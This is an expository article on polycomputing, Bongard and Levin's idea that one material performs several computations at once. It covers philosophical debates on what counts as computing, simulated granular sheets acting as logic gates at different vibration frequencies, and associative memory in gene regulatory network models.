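# Polycomputing: Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin on many computations in one material

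## What polycomputing means and what counts as an observer

In polycomputing, one piece of material performs several computations in the same place and at the same time, with results that different observers can read. The term comes from Joshua Bongard, a roboticist at the University of Vermont, and Michael Levin, a biologist at the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University. They set out the idea in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, which appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and in *Biomimetics* in March 2023. The two had already worked together for some years on research involving both robots and living tissue. With Sam Kriegman and Douglas Blackiston, they had made xenobots, small clumps of frog skin cells that move on their own and can gather loose cells into further clumps. The cells have an unaltered frog genome, though no frog ancestor lived that way.

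The paper's title plays on "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman argued that engineers could make vast progress by learning to manipulate matter at ever smaller scales. Bongard and Levin argue that evolution cannot improve an existing organism this way because working parts already occupy every smaller scale. Instead, it gives those parts new functions while they keep their old ones, which Bongard and Levin call overloading.

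### The definition

Bongard and Levin's provisional definition of polycomputing requires more than one computation, with the results available in the same place at the same time. Those requirements alone would be too broad, because they would include a struck metal plate, which vibrates at many frequencies at once and so carries a complicated result at every point. Two further conditions exclude such cases. Evolution must have shaped the material, or someone must be able to design it, to give particular results, such as the outputs of digital logic. Another part of the material or a separate device, called an observer, must also be able to read and use those results.

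The wording is somewhat loose. The abstract mentions different observers, while the definition requires only one or more, so a single observer that picks up two results fits the definition but perhaps not the abstract. "Can be designed" is also much looser than "has been designed". Bongard and Levin vary in how strictly they apply the idea. They write in one passage that researchers have so far demonstrated polycomputing only in vibrating materials, and in another that biology is rife with it on all scales.

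Polycomputing requires a component to perform more than one function at the same spatial scale and the same time. Bongard and Levin contrast this with myosin, the motor protein of muscle. Myosin contracts a muscle fibre, which helps to move a leg, so it performs two functions at the same time but at different scales. It can also serve walking now and tree climbing later, which are functions at the same scale but at different times. Bongard and Levin concede that it is difficult to see how a component could meet both requirements, and one of their own illustrations does not. They imagine an organism that provides a computational result to one observer while the waste heat from that computation warms a cold parasite. The parasite benefits, but it is hard to say what second computation it has read.

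The logic function AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, while XOR gives 1 when exactly one of them is. A serial machine computes AND first and then XOR. A parallel machine computes both at once, in two separate circuits. In superposed processing, one device computes both at the same time and in the same place. Despite its name, superposed processing does not require quantum physics. Bongard and colleagues obtained AND and XOR from a single grain in a simulated sheet of packed grains, with each answer at its own frequency of vibration.

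### When is something a computer?

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) reported in *When does a physical system compute?* that researchers who study unusual computers had reached no consensus on how to tell whether a physical system is computing. Bongard and Levin consider a thing a computer, in a given context, to the degree that treating it as one lets an observer predict and control it better than rival descriptions do, and they do not look for a single fact of the matter. Their definition makes the question experimental, because a researcher can specify a computational description and find out what new experiments or interventions it makes possible. The answer is provisional, since a better description may turn up. Bongard and Levin compare their approach to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as having beliefs and goals wherever that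 helps to predict its behaviour. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) defends a similar view, that computation is always oriented to a user or observer, against the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's demand for an objective definition.

Bongard and Levin give the example of an ordinary computer in the first microseconds after someone switches it on. At first, the laws of electricity are the best guide to what the circuits will do. As the machine settles, it becomes more useful to describe it as following an algorithm, and someone who kept using Maxwell's equations would program it poorly. On this view, the change from device to computer is a shift in how useful the two descriptions are to an observer. Bongard and Levin similarly exclude combustion engines and flywheels from the class of computing machines for now, but would include them if somebody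 found a way to get computation out of them.

The observer in these cases is a person with a theory. Bongard and Levin extend the role to the parts of a living system and its neighbours, such as cells, tissues and parasites, which all exploit some aspect of what goes on around them. These observers have no theories to compare, so their ways of reading a process are judged by the adaptive advantage they bring. Bongard and Levin therefore hold that an organism polycomputes whether or not a scientist is watching. They cite earlier work along these lines by Stepney and Kendon (2021), *The representational entity in physical computing*. In that theory, computing happens only where some entity represents physical states as abstract ones, and Stepney and Kendon argue that a bacterium can be that entity.

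The two standards, prediction and control for one and survival for the other, differ more than the shared word "observer" suggests. An organism can benefit from a process that doesn't meaningfully compute anything, as a parasite does from its host's warmth. Still, counting organisms as observers makes observer-dependence less subjective than it sounds, because an experimenter can measure whether a cell does better by responding to a signal, regardless of how the experimenter prefers to describe the cell.

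### Rocks and walls

If what a system computes depends on how someone reads it, perhaps any system can be said to compute anything. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the philosopher John Searle argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it matched the program's structure. Hilary Putnam had offered a detailed proof of a similar claim in 1988. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the reasoning with a rock that warms in the morning sun.

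A machine might have two states, 0 and 1, and always switch from one to the other. We can label four successive temperatures of the rock as in the middle column here.

| Rock's temperature | Labels for an alternating machine | Labels for a latch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 16 °C | 1 | 1 |
| 17 °C | 0 | 1 |
| 18 °C | 1 | 1 |

The rock passes through 0101, just as the machine does. The right-hand column labels the same temperatures differently and yields 0111, the behaviour of a latch, which switches on once and stays on. If any mapping is allowed, the rock performs both computations in the same place at the same time, and so does everything else, which would make polycomputing a worthless idea. Putnam's proof generalises this relabelling. He assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, divides a period into intervals, and assigns the intervals to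 the states of any machine without inputs.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that such labels record only what the object did, while a machine's definition also covers what it would do in other circumstances. The alternating machine goes from 0 to 1 however it reached 0, whereas a rock at 15 °C in the evening will probably cool. A real implementation must get these counterfactual transitions right, including those from states that never occurred that day.

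Chalmers then found a loophole in his own reply. Suppose an object contains a clock (any part that steps reliably through a sequence of states) and a dial (any part that stays where it is set). One can map the combined positions of clock and dial onto any inputless machine and get every counterfactual right. Most physical objects probably contain both a clock and a dial. Chalmers concluded that inputless machines are too simple to matter. Adding inputs helps, but an object with a dial and a running record of its inputs can still be mapped onto any machine with the same input-output behaviour. He therefore required the machine's state to have several components, each in its own region of the object and each changing in response to the others according to the machine's rules. A fake implementation is still possible in theory, but one with three components would have to triple in size at every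 step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps.

The demand for separate regions applies to the components of a single computation, so two computations can still share the same regions. In Bongard's sheet, the two input grains and the output grain sit apart from one another, and AND and XOR both use all three. If one instead describes the sheet as a single machine with two outputs, both outputs occupy the same grain and the sheet fails the strict rule, though Chalmers allowed that a weaker form of independence might be enough. He also thought it commonplace for one system to implement several computations at once. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argued in 2012 that the available theories of implementation allow this even for complex automata. So one can accept Bongard and Levin's case for polycomputing without sharing their doubt that there is an objective fact about which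 computations a material performs.

Counterfactuals still leave some choices open. Consider an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high means 1, the gate computes AND. If high means 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the gate computes OR. Both readings are correct for every input. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, make the general point that the physical facts alone do not determine how to divide a system into states, where to draw its boundary or how to map it onto a computation. Searle had conceded that a tighter definition might stop the wall from running WordStar. His deeper complaint was that someone must still treat the physical states as symbols, and he asked who inside a brain could do that.

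Bongard and Levin's answer to that question is other cells. Their conditions of plurality, place and time don't exclude the rock, as the table shows. The requirement of evolution or design does exclude it on a strict reading, but only because of the rock's history. On the looser reading ("can be designed"), the requirement hardly excludes the rock at all.

The rock is excluded mainly because reading 0101 off it isn't useful. An observer must first measure the rock's temperature, which already carries more information than the labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a formal version of this point by Neal Anderson and Piccinini, who require a physical state to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The rock fails because its temperature also reveals which 0 or which 1 in the sequence it has reached. Control is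 the more demanding half of Bongard and Levin's test, because controlling a system requires knowing how it would respond to untried inputs, so Chalmers's counterfactuals matter here too.

Some doubtful cases still pass the observer test. A lizard that used the rock's warmth to tell the time of day would benefit from reading it, but few people would call the rock a computer for that reason. The gate with two labellings also passes if two devices downstream use opposite conventions, though this would be a weak example of polycomputing because the gate produces only one output bit under two names. AND and XOR at separate frequencies are a better example because relabelling 0s and 1s can't convert one into the other. AND outputs 1 for one of the four possible input pairs, while XOR outputs 1 for two. Usefulness also explains error poorly. On the mechanistic account that Piccinini favours, a computer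 is a mechanism whose function is to compute something, so a broken adding machine gets its sums wrong. By the observer test, the machine is either just less useful or correctly computing some odd function.

### How much the observer contributes

With the wall and WordStar, the person who draws up the mapping does all the computation. The system and its observer can also share the work, and Cavaliere and Leupold (2009), in *Complexity through the Observation of Simple Systems*, survey a formal way to study this, called "computing by observing". The output is a record of what the system did along the way, rather than its final state alone. In their main example, the system is a grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols until only finished ones remain. The observer is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed amount of memory. It scans each intermediate string and writes down one letter,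 nothing, or a mark that disqualifies the whole run.

They pair one grammar with two observers. Its rules let S turn into A, A into AB or C, B into C, and C into t; a few more rules produce runs of the letter p. The first observer writes *a* whatever the string. Its records are simply rows of two or more *a*'s, a pattern that a finite automaton can recognise unaided. The second writes nothing for S, *a* for an A followed by any number of Bs, *b* for Cs followed by any remaining Bs, and *c* once finished t's appear at the front. It disqualifies everything else. After the opening S, one run goes

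A, AB, ABB, CBB, CCB, CCC, tCC, ttC, ttt

and the record reads *aaabbbccc*. Every accepted run gives equal numbers of *a*, *b* and *c*, in that order. No context-free grammar, the class to which this one belongs, can generate that set of strings by itself.

The observer has a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot count to arbitrary numbers. The equal numbers come from the grammar, in which every symbol has to pass through each stage, and the observer picks out the orderly runs and discards the rest. The observer's contribution can be very large. Cavaliere and Leupold report that a single fixed context-free grammar yields every language that any computer program could list, given a suitable observer for each. Results of this kind seem to require an observer that can disqualify runs.

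If a context-free grammar can hold only a bounded number of unfinished symbols at a time, any observer of this type will produce only records that a finite automaton could produce alone. This limit does not apply to a model of DNA strands sticking together, although by the usual measure that model is weaker than the simplest grammars. Cavaliere and Leupold suggest that this is because the model can write at each position twice, once on each strand.

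A claim that a material computes a function is incomplete without a description of the observer who reads the result, because a capable observer may be doing much of the computation. With Bongard's sheet of grains, the observer does fairly little of it, since getting AND or XOR only requires measuring how strongly one grain vibrates at a chosen frequency.

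## A material that computes two logic functions at once

The main engineered example of polycomputing is a simulated sheet of grains that acts as both an AND gate and an XOR gate. Atoosa Parsa of the University of Vermont designed it with Bongard and with colleagues at Yale and the City College of New York. In *Evolution of Acoustic Logic Gates in Granular Metamaterials* (2022), Parsa, Wang and colleagues first showed that they could make AND and XOR gates by choosing where particular grains go. *Evolving Programmable Computational Metamaterials* (2022) describes their subsequent search for a single arrangement that works as both gates.

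### From vibrations to bits

The material is a granular metamaterial, a sheet of packed grains whose arrangement and stiffness give it a chosen response to vibration. Its grains are 30 frictionless disks of equal size and mass on a 5 by 6 hexagonal lattice. Each disk is either soft or ten times stiffer. Neighbouring disks push each other apart when they overlap and exert no force once they separate.

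Two disks on one side serve as inputs and one on the other side as the output. To enter a 1, the simulation shakes an input disk from side to side by a tenth of its diameter, and to enter a 0, it doesn't shake the disk. A strong vibration of the output disk counts as 1 and a weak one as 0. A packing like this passes some frequencies and weakens others, depending on where the stiff disks sit, so it can respond to the same bits differently at different frequencies.

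Parsa and colleagues measure the response by its gain, with every amplitude taken at the driving frequency:

gain = output amplitude ÷ sum of the two input amplitudes

If G₁₀ and G₀₁ are the gains when only one input vibrates, and G₁₁ is the gain when both do, the two scores are:

AND-ness = G₁₁ ÷ ½(G₁₀ + G₀₁), at frequency 7

XOR-ness = ½(G₁₀ + G₀₁) ÷ G₁₁, at frequency 10

The frequencies are in the simulator's own units, and the choice of 7 and 10 was largely arbitrary. Input 00 needs no score because the sheet stays still when nothing shakes it, and 0 is the correct output for both functions.

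Gain is the output amplitude divided by the total input amplitude, which is twice as large with two vibrating inputs as with one. An AND-ness or XOR-ness of 1 therefore means that two inputs move the output twice as much as one does, which is the wrong behaviour for XOR. A single input moves the output more than both together only when XOR-ness is above 2.

Each of the 30 disks can be soft or stiff, so there are 1,073,741,824 possible designs. Parsa and colleagues searched them with an evolutionary algorithm, which switched disks between soft and stiff, recombined designs, and favoured those that no other design beat on both scores. They ran it five times from different random starts, each time with a population of 50 designs for 250 generations. Each run produced a range of compromises, from strong AND gates to strong XOR gates, and the team examined one from the middle of that range.

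For comparison, they also drew 5,000 random designs for each score.

| Score | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND-ness | 0.026 | 0.760 | 7.88 |
| XOR-ness | 0.21 | 1.622 | 60.24 |

In a sheet with the mean XOR-ness, two inputs move the output about 1.2 times as much as one, so the sheet isn't an XOR gate. But the highest scores show that a few thousand random designs can include a good gate of either kind. The hard part is getting both gates from one sheet, and we can learn little about that from the random comparison because the two functions were scored separately.

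### Adding two bits

A half adder, the circuit that adds two single bits, needs one AND and one XOR. AND gives the carry and XOR gives the sum, so 1 + 1 comes out as binary 10, or two.

| Inputs | Carry (AND, frequency 7) | Sum (XOR, frequency 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

For each input of 1, Parsa and colleagues shook the corresponding disk at both frequencies at once. They then read the carry and the sum from the same output disk, as two peaks in its spectrum. The sheet mostly passed this, the most direct test of the "same time" requirement in the definition of polycomputing.

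The weak case was input 10. The output should have been still at frequency 7 and moving at frequency 10, but the two peaks were almost equally high. Applying one threshold to both peaks would give either zero or three for 1 + 0. Separate thresholds might give the right answer. Parsa and colleagues suggest using frequencies further apart, or more grains.

The scoring probably contributed to the problem. Both scores average the 01 and 10 cases, so a good result in one can offset a poor result in the other. Neither score compares the peak at 7 with the peak at 10. The search also tested each frequency separately, while the half adder uses them together.

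### Two NAND gates in one grain

A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build every Boolean function from NAND gates alone. For example, feeding the same bit to both inputs gives NOT, and a NOT after a NAND gives AND. In *Universal Mechanical Polycomputation in Granular Matter*, Parsa, Witthaus and colleagues (2023) therefore tried to evolve a sheet whose output disk acts as one NAND gate at 10 Hz and another at 20 Hz.

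NAND must output 1 when both inputs are 0, which a motionless sheet cannot do. The team added a power source, a fourth special disk that vibrates whatever the inputs are. They also allowed each disk to have any stiffness from 1 to 10 and allowed the search to move the input disks. The score, which had previously involved averaging, was now the largest error in any of the four input cases, measured against target gains of 1, 1, 1 and 0. For a single NAND gate at 10 Hz, the error fell to about 0.1 after 500 generations.

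They then doubled the population to 100 and selected for both frequencies. The chosen design had what they call moderate amounts of NAND-ness at each. In principle, the two gates could work on different pairs of bits, giving sixteen input combinations. The paper reports the response at 10 Hz and at 20 Hz but no trial of all sixteen combinations, so this design is weaker evidence of simultaneous computing than the half adder.

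The designated output disk was a poor place to read the answer. In all five of the best single-NAND sheets, another disk was a much better NAND gate, so an observer reading that disk could get a cleaner result than from the output. In the two-frequency sheet, another disk did at least as well as the output at both frequencies. Parsa and colleagues take the spread of NAND-ness across the sheet as a sign of robustness, but they didn't test what happens when a disk fails.

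They did test noise, using one of the single-NAND designs. Random vibration on the inputs did not disturb the gate as long as the signal-to-noise ratio stayed above about −20 dB, the level at which noise has a hundred times the power of the signal. Most of that noise did not affect the result because it was spread over all frequencies and the output is read at only one.

### Where does the logic happen?

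In the 2023 paper, Parsa and colleagues describe the sheet's steady response as a superposition of normal modes, the patterns in which it naturally vibrates. This describes a linear material, where the response to two waves is the sum of the responses to each. Logic usually needs a more abrupt response. The papers don't cover how much logic a linear sheet could perform, but this is easy to work out from their formulas.

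Suppose the first input alone produces a wave *a* at the output and the second alone produces *b*, each with its own size and phase. In a linear sheet, both inputs together produce *a* + *b*. If an input set to 0 stays still, the gain formula gives

AND-ness = |a + b| ÷ (|a| + |b|)

The amplitude of two combined waves cannot exceed the sum of their separate amplitudes, so AND-ness cannot exceed 1. At any one frequency, XOR-ness is the reciprocal of AND-ness, so it cannot fall below 1, and it grows without limit as the two waves come closer to cancelling. A linear sheet can therefore make an excellent XOR gate but only a mediocre AND gate.

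The random designs break both limits, with AND-ness as high as 7.88 and XOR-ness as low as 0.21. The contacts between grains must therefore behave nonlinearly, provided that a disk whose input is 0 stays still. If it were free to move, it could swing against the driven disk and cancel part of the signal, and even a linear sheet might then score above 1. The 2022 description of a 0 as a vibration of zero amplitude suggests that the disk stays still. Parsa, O'Hern and colleagues explicitly set its displacement to zero in a later simulation, reported in *Gradient-based Design of Computational Granular Crystals* (2024).

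The nonlinearity likely arises because the disks push each other but never pull. At the stated packing density, a rough estimate is that neighbours at rest overlap by less than about 2% of a diameter, while the inputs move by 10%, so disks near the inputs probably keep losing contact and colliding again. This may also help explain the half adder's weak case, because waves of different frequencies can interact in a nonlinear material but not in a linear one.

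High AND-ness is thus evidence that the material does some of the logic itself, but a working NAND gate is not, because adding waves and applying a threshold to the result is enough to produce NAND. If the power source contributes a wave of amplitude 1 and each input contributes a wave of −0.5 (half as strong and exactly out of step), the output amplitudes for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Counting any amplitude above 0.25 as a 1 then gives NAND.

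Other phases work even better. If the source and the two inputs send waves of equal size a third of a cycle apart, the amplitude is 1 for the source alone, 1 for the source with either input, and 0 for all three together, which cancel. Addition alone therefore gives a perfect NAND, as long as whoever reads the output measures amplitude and ignores phase. NAND is a nonlinear function, as Parsa and colleagues stress, but measuring an amplitude is also a nonlinear operation, so this simple measurement can be the step that turns waves into logic.

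Distinct output levels matter most when one gate feeds another, because no outside reader cleans up the signal between them. In *Programming nanomechanical computation with light*, for example, Guo, Drost and colleagues (2026) used lasers to drive a vibrating silicon beam and control how nonlinear its response was. With the nonlinearity off, the beam could not meet their standard for a logic gate, which requires the output levels to be more distinct than the input levels. When they turned it on, the vibration jumped from low to high as the drive increased.

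To get NAND, they added a constant drive out of phase with the inputs, so that two 1s cancelled it. The total drive follows the same 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 pattern as above, but the beam's own jump acts as the threshold. They also coupled three modes of vibration in one beam to make an AND gate whose inputs and output were all mechanical. Nobody has yet reported connecting two of the grain gates in this way, so building any logic circuit from NAND gates has yet to be demonstrated in grains.

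### Has anyone built one?

No one seems to have published a demonstration of a physical sheet of grains that computes two functions at once. In 2023, Parsa and colleagues called this a future challenge. They had made silicone grains, each with a core of Field's metal, an alloy that melts at a low temperature, and a small heater inside to change the grain's stiffness. They could sustain a normal mode in a flat array of these grains by shaking one of them, which is a necessary first step but does not make the array a logic gate.

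The 2024 work was also done only in simulation, and its results raise doubts about the search method. On a larger 10 by 11 lattice with more realistic contacts, an evolutionary search for one gate at a time produced an AND gate that failed when both inputs were 1 and an XOR gate that barely moved when only one input was 1. It did not do significantly better than random search. A method that follows the gradient of the error found working gates with about 1,500 simulations per run instead of 300,000, but unlike the evolutionary search, it cannot produce a range of compromises between two functions. The same project led to *Refractive Computation* (2024), a paper by Beaulieu and colleagues on running logic gates in parallel at different driving frequencies.

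Other devices performed parallel mechanical logic earlier. In 2011, Imran Mahboob and colleagues published "Interconnect-free parallel logic circuits in a single mechanical resonator" in *Nature Communications*. They encoded bits as oscillations at different frequencies in one resonator, mixed them to make AND, OR and XOR gates, and ran gates simultaneously. This looks like polycomputing by Bongard and Levin's definition, done in real hardware more than a decade before the term existed.

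Automatic design isn't new either. *Evolution in Materio*, an earlier project, used artificial evolution to make a liquid crystal distinguish tones, and *Computing via material topology optimisation* (2017) includes an XOR gate and a one-bit half adder. The grain researchers can still claim, as they roughly do, to be the first to use an automatic search to pack several logic functions into one two-dimensional granular material.

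*Parallel mechanical computing* (Mousa and Nouh, 2024) made a broader claim, to be the first attempt to process independent tasks simultaneously in one engineered structure. Given the 2011 resonator and the 2022 grains, that is true at most for the paper's own kind of machine, an analogue computer that performs calculus on sound waves. The shape of the incoming wave is the input function. One layer of small resonators splits the wave into its spatial frequencies, a second reweights them, and a third recombines them into a wave that represents the answer.

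In Mousa and Nouh's simulation, the resonators in the middle layer also change height 250 times a second. This shifts part of the 3.45 kHz input down to 3.20 kHz, and each frequency gets its own weighting. At the far side, the wave at 3.45 kHz is the derivative of the input and the one at 3.20 kHz is its integral. The derivative was very accurate and the integral somewhat less so. They call the integral hidden because only someone who knows to look at 3.20 kHz will find it. Two observers can get different results from the same place. Like the grains, this material has only been simulated.

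Guo and colleagues' beam, by contrast, is real, and they got all six standard two-input gates from it without changing what counts as 0 or 1. But they had to retune it between gates, so it performs its functions one after another. This makes it programmable, like myosin that serves first walking and then climbing, but it isn't polycomputing.

### What the engineers hope for

Denser computing is the most obvious potential benefit, since a machine needs fewer patches of material and less wiring between them if each patch can serve as several gates. The half adder supports this in principle, but it uses 30 grains for two gates, and the 2024 model assumes grains between a millimetre and a centimetre across. Parsa and colleagues say they do not claim better performance than electronics. A useful machine would also need many more parts. Serra-Garcia's *Turing complete mechanical processor via automated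 nonlinear system design* (2019) translates computer code into networks of masses and springs, and its models can have more than 10,000 oscillating degrees of freedom.

Packing more gates into the same frequency range saves space, but it also makes each answer slower to read because the frequencies are closer together. Telling two vibrations apart requires observing them for roughly the inverse of the gap between their frequencies, which is about a tenth of a second for 10 Hz and 20 Hz.

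A second hope is to build robots whose bodies do some of the computing. Parsa and colleagues imagine a robot made from a single material, in which different regions handle sensing, control and movement and communicate by vibration. The best physical evidence for this idea comes from a different device, a chain of 11 acrylic and steel modules that adjusts its own length to block incoming vibrations. Zhang, Deshmukh and Wang (2023) built it and described it in *Uncovering multifunctional mechano-intelligence in and through phononic metastructures harnessing physical reservoir computing*.

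A weighted sum of the vibrations along the chain determines how far a motor stretches it. After training on 128 frequencies, the system set the chain to a length within the blocking range for all 32 new frequencies tested. With other settings, the same approach produced the basic logic gates. The chain does only part of the computing, since it still depends on a laser to measure the vibrations and on a trained calculation outside the material.

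Bongard and Levin also suggest that polycomputing might reduce catastrophic interference, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill as it learns a new one. If each skill had its own frequency, learning the second might leave the first intact. The grain experiments offer little support for this so far, because the search selected for both functions from the start and never had to add one to a sheet that already performed the other. Both functions also depend on the same 30 disks, so stiffening a disk to improve XOR can spoil AND. The population's average score sometimes fell as the search accepted designs that were better on one function and worse on the other. A fairer test would evolve a sheet for AND, then select only for XOR, and measure how well the sheet still performs AND.

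## How living systems get several functions from one mechanism

The grain researchers had to choose the stiffness of every disk to get two functions from one sheet. Levin's group has instead left biological mechanisms as they are and looked for ways of using them that produce new functions. The group has worked mostly with gene regulatory networks, sets of genes that raise or lower one another's activity, and Bongard and Levin rely heavily on the results.

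### Training a gene network

Pavlov's dogs at first salivated at food but not at a bell. After hearing the bell repeatedly at mealtimes, they salivated at the bell too. Food is the unconditioned stimulus, the bell is the conditioned stimulus, and salivation is the response. Levin's group gives these three roles to three genes. At the start, the response gene must react to the "food" gene but not to the "bell" gene. The researchers stimulate both together, let the network settle, and then stimulate the bell gene alone. If the response gene now reacts, the network has an associative memory.

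A network can learn this without any change in its connections. Suppose that genes are either on or off, that U is the food gene, C the bell gene and R the response, and that a fourth gene, M, holds the memory:

M is on if M was already on, or if U and C are both on.

R is on if U is on, or if M and C are both on.

Before training, M is off and only U can turn R on. Stimulating U and C together turns M on, and M then keeps itself on, so C alone can now turn R on under the same rules.

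Biswas, Manicka, Hoel and Levin published the first search for such memories in *iScience* in 2021, using Boolean models, in which every gene is on or off. *Methods For Modulating The Function Of Biological Regulatory Networks*, a 2022 patent application by Levin and Biswas, describes such a search of 35 published networks. The search found associative memory in two of them, a model of neuroblastoma (a childhood cancer) and a model of how T cells specialise. One of the application's figures also shows it in a model of the mammalian cell cycle, which doesn't match that count. In the neuroblastoma model, the gene WEE1 acts as the food, TPX2 as the bell and PP2A as the salivation.

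Real genes have degrees of activity, so Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, looked for five kinds of memory in 35 models made of differential equations. Some of the models describe proteins or metabolites instead of genes. They tried every way to assign the three roles to the nodes of each network. A network with *n* nodes has *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) such assignments, which is 6 for three nodes and 720 for ten, the average size. To stimulate a node, they held it at 100 times its normal maximum or a hundredth of its normal minimum, and they counted a response if the third node's average level doubled or halved.

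| Memory | Training | What shows the memory |
|---|---|---|
| UCS-based | Unconditioned stimulus alone | The response outlasts the stimulus |
| Pairing | Both stimuli together | The response outlasts the stimuli |
| Transfer | Unconditioned stimulus alone | The neutral stimulus now works |
| Associative | Both stimuli together | The neutral stimulus now works |
| Consolidation | Both stimuli together | The neutral stimulus works, but only after a delay |

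Only associative and consolidation memory resemble Pavlovian conditioning. In transfer memory, the neutral stimulus starts to trigger the response without any pairing. Psychologists rule out this effect before they call a result conditioning.

Biswas and colleagues found at least one kind of memory in 31 of the 35 models, and three of the four exceptions had fewer than four nodes. Most memories survived random noise, but 12 of the 30 networks with UCS-based memory lost more than half of it after long waits. The earlier Boolean search found more memory in vertebrate networks than in invertebrate ones, but this search did not.

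Some form of memory is common in these models, but Pavlovian (associative) memory is much less so, at least in the Boolean networks, where only two or three of 35 showed it. In Thoughtforms Life's *conversation 2 between chris fields richard watson and mike levin*, Levin describes associative learning as "pretty prevalent" across 60 biological networks and quite rare in random ones, but "prevalent" doesn't fit the Boolean results.

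### Did evolution favour memory?

For comparison with the biological networks, Biswas and colleagues generated 500 random ten-node networks with similar numbers and patterns of connections. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks and held up better there when the researchers added or removed connections at random. Biswas and colleagues suggest that evolution may have selected for memory.

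A weakness of the comparison is that each biological model has its own chemical equations, while all the random networks use one standard equation for gene activity, in which a gene's level decays unless other genes sustain it. One biological example is a three-node model of MAPK, a signalling protein that can carry zero, one or two phosphate groups. The researchers held the two-phosphate form at 100 times its normal maximum, and the one-phosphate form kept rising after they stopped. They attribute simple memories like this to feedback loops.

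The result may have a less interesting explanation. If the model only converts the protein between its three forms and never makes or destroys it, holding one form at such a high level adds a lot of protein that the model cannot remove. The response would stay high for that reason alone, whereas in a random network the surplus would decay. A fairer control would keep each model's own equations and shuffle its connections. The Boolean search came closer to this, because it compared each network with randomised versions of itself. The real networks still stood out in how well the presence of one kind of memory predicted another.

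### One network, several memories

The memory a gene network shows depends on which genes the researchers stimulate and which one they read. Bongard and Levin find this the most striking result, because it suggests that engineers, neighbouring cells or parasites could each use the same network differently by acting on different genes. But the basic search tests each choice of genes separately, from a fresh start each time. It therefore shows what the network could learn, but not whether the network can do more than one of these things at the same time, as polycomputing requires.

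Biswas and colleagues tested whether a network can hold two memories at once. Two memories based on an unconditioned stimulus often coexisted. When they trained two associative memories one after the other, every network, biological or random, lost both. When they trained both at the same time, two biological networks kept both memories for some choices of genes, as did about half of the random networks. Biswas and colleagues suggest that biological networks may have less spare capacity because they have already evolved to do particular jobs.

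This is the most direct test of polycomputing in the gene-network work, and the biological networks did badly. Learning a second association erased the first, which counts against the hope that polycomputing will prevent catastrophic interference.

A network might still polycompute by holding one memory while it performs its usual function. Bongard and Levin's examples include pathways that regulate the body and learn at the same time. The searches can't confirm this, because they measured the chosen response but didn't test whether, for example, a trained model of the cell cycle would still drive cell division.

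Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, studied how training affects a network as a whole. They used causal emergence, a measure of how far an integrated system is more than the sum of its parts. It rose with training in 29 biological networks, in five distinct patterns. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, describes further stimuli that erase a memory, again without rewiring, and reports that the gains in causal emergence persist. If so, causal emergence can't be a direct measure of what the network remembers. It also doesn't measure how many computations a network performs, since a highly integrated network might compute only one thing.

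### Evidence from living cells

All of these results come from simulations, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that a network may behave differently inside a cell. Researchers have seen learning of several kinds in living cells, but none of it quite tests the models:

- *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (2008) describes an experiment in which *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, learned to avoid a vibration paired with an electric shock. The experiment did not rule out sensitisation, in which the shocks alone would have made the cell jumpier.
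- *Escherichia coli* bacteria link stimuli that usually arrive in a fixed order, an ability that *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* (2025) calls temporal associative learning. The species evolved this link over many generations, so it isn't something that a single bacterium learns.
- Synthetic biologists have put a Pavlovian circuit into *E. coli*. According to *Using Sub-Network Combinations to Scale Up an Enumeration Method*, it consists of two AND gates, an OR gate and a one-bit memory, which are exactly the parts needed for the two rules above. Living cells can therefore run such a circuit, but here people designed it.
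- In 2024, Kukushkin and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that human cells other than neurons show the massed-spaced effect, in which several separate exposures leave a stronger memory than one long one. This is real memory in ordinary cells, but it involves no association between two stimuli.

Lissek (2025) likewise cites only modelling studies for associative memory in gene networks. The missing experiment would pair two stimuli in an unmodified cell, show that the pairing matters, and trace the memory to the network in the model. Levin and Biswas's patent application already claims medical uses, such as giving a patient a drug together with an inert substance until the inert substance works alone. Pigozzi and colleagues disclose that Levin also receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to use the learning abilities of molecular networks in medicine.

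### Sorting the biological examples

Bongard and Levin list 20 examples of biological polycomputing, from single molecules to whole brains. Each involves more than one function, but not every function is a computation. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes computation as a physical mechanism changing the values of physical representations. By this definition, a material computes only if something in it stands for something else. The table applies this test to some of the listed examples and to the parasite that lives off its host's waste heat.

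| Example | More than one computation? | Same place and time? |
|---|---|---|
| Bioelectric networks | Plausible | Probably |
| Overlapping genes | Two decodings of one sequence | Same DNA, but perhaps not the same moment |
| Orb webs | Possibly two signals | Yes |
| Gene networks with several memories | Yes, in models | Rarely |
| Genes with many effects | Not shown | Often different tissues or stages of life |
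| ATP as fuel and as a neurotransmitter | No | Separate molecules do each job |
| Mitochondria that focus light | No | Yes |
| Waste heat that warms a parasite | One at most | Yes |

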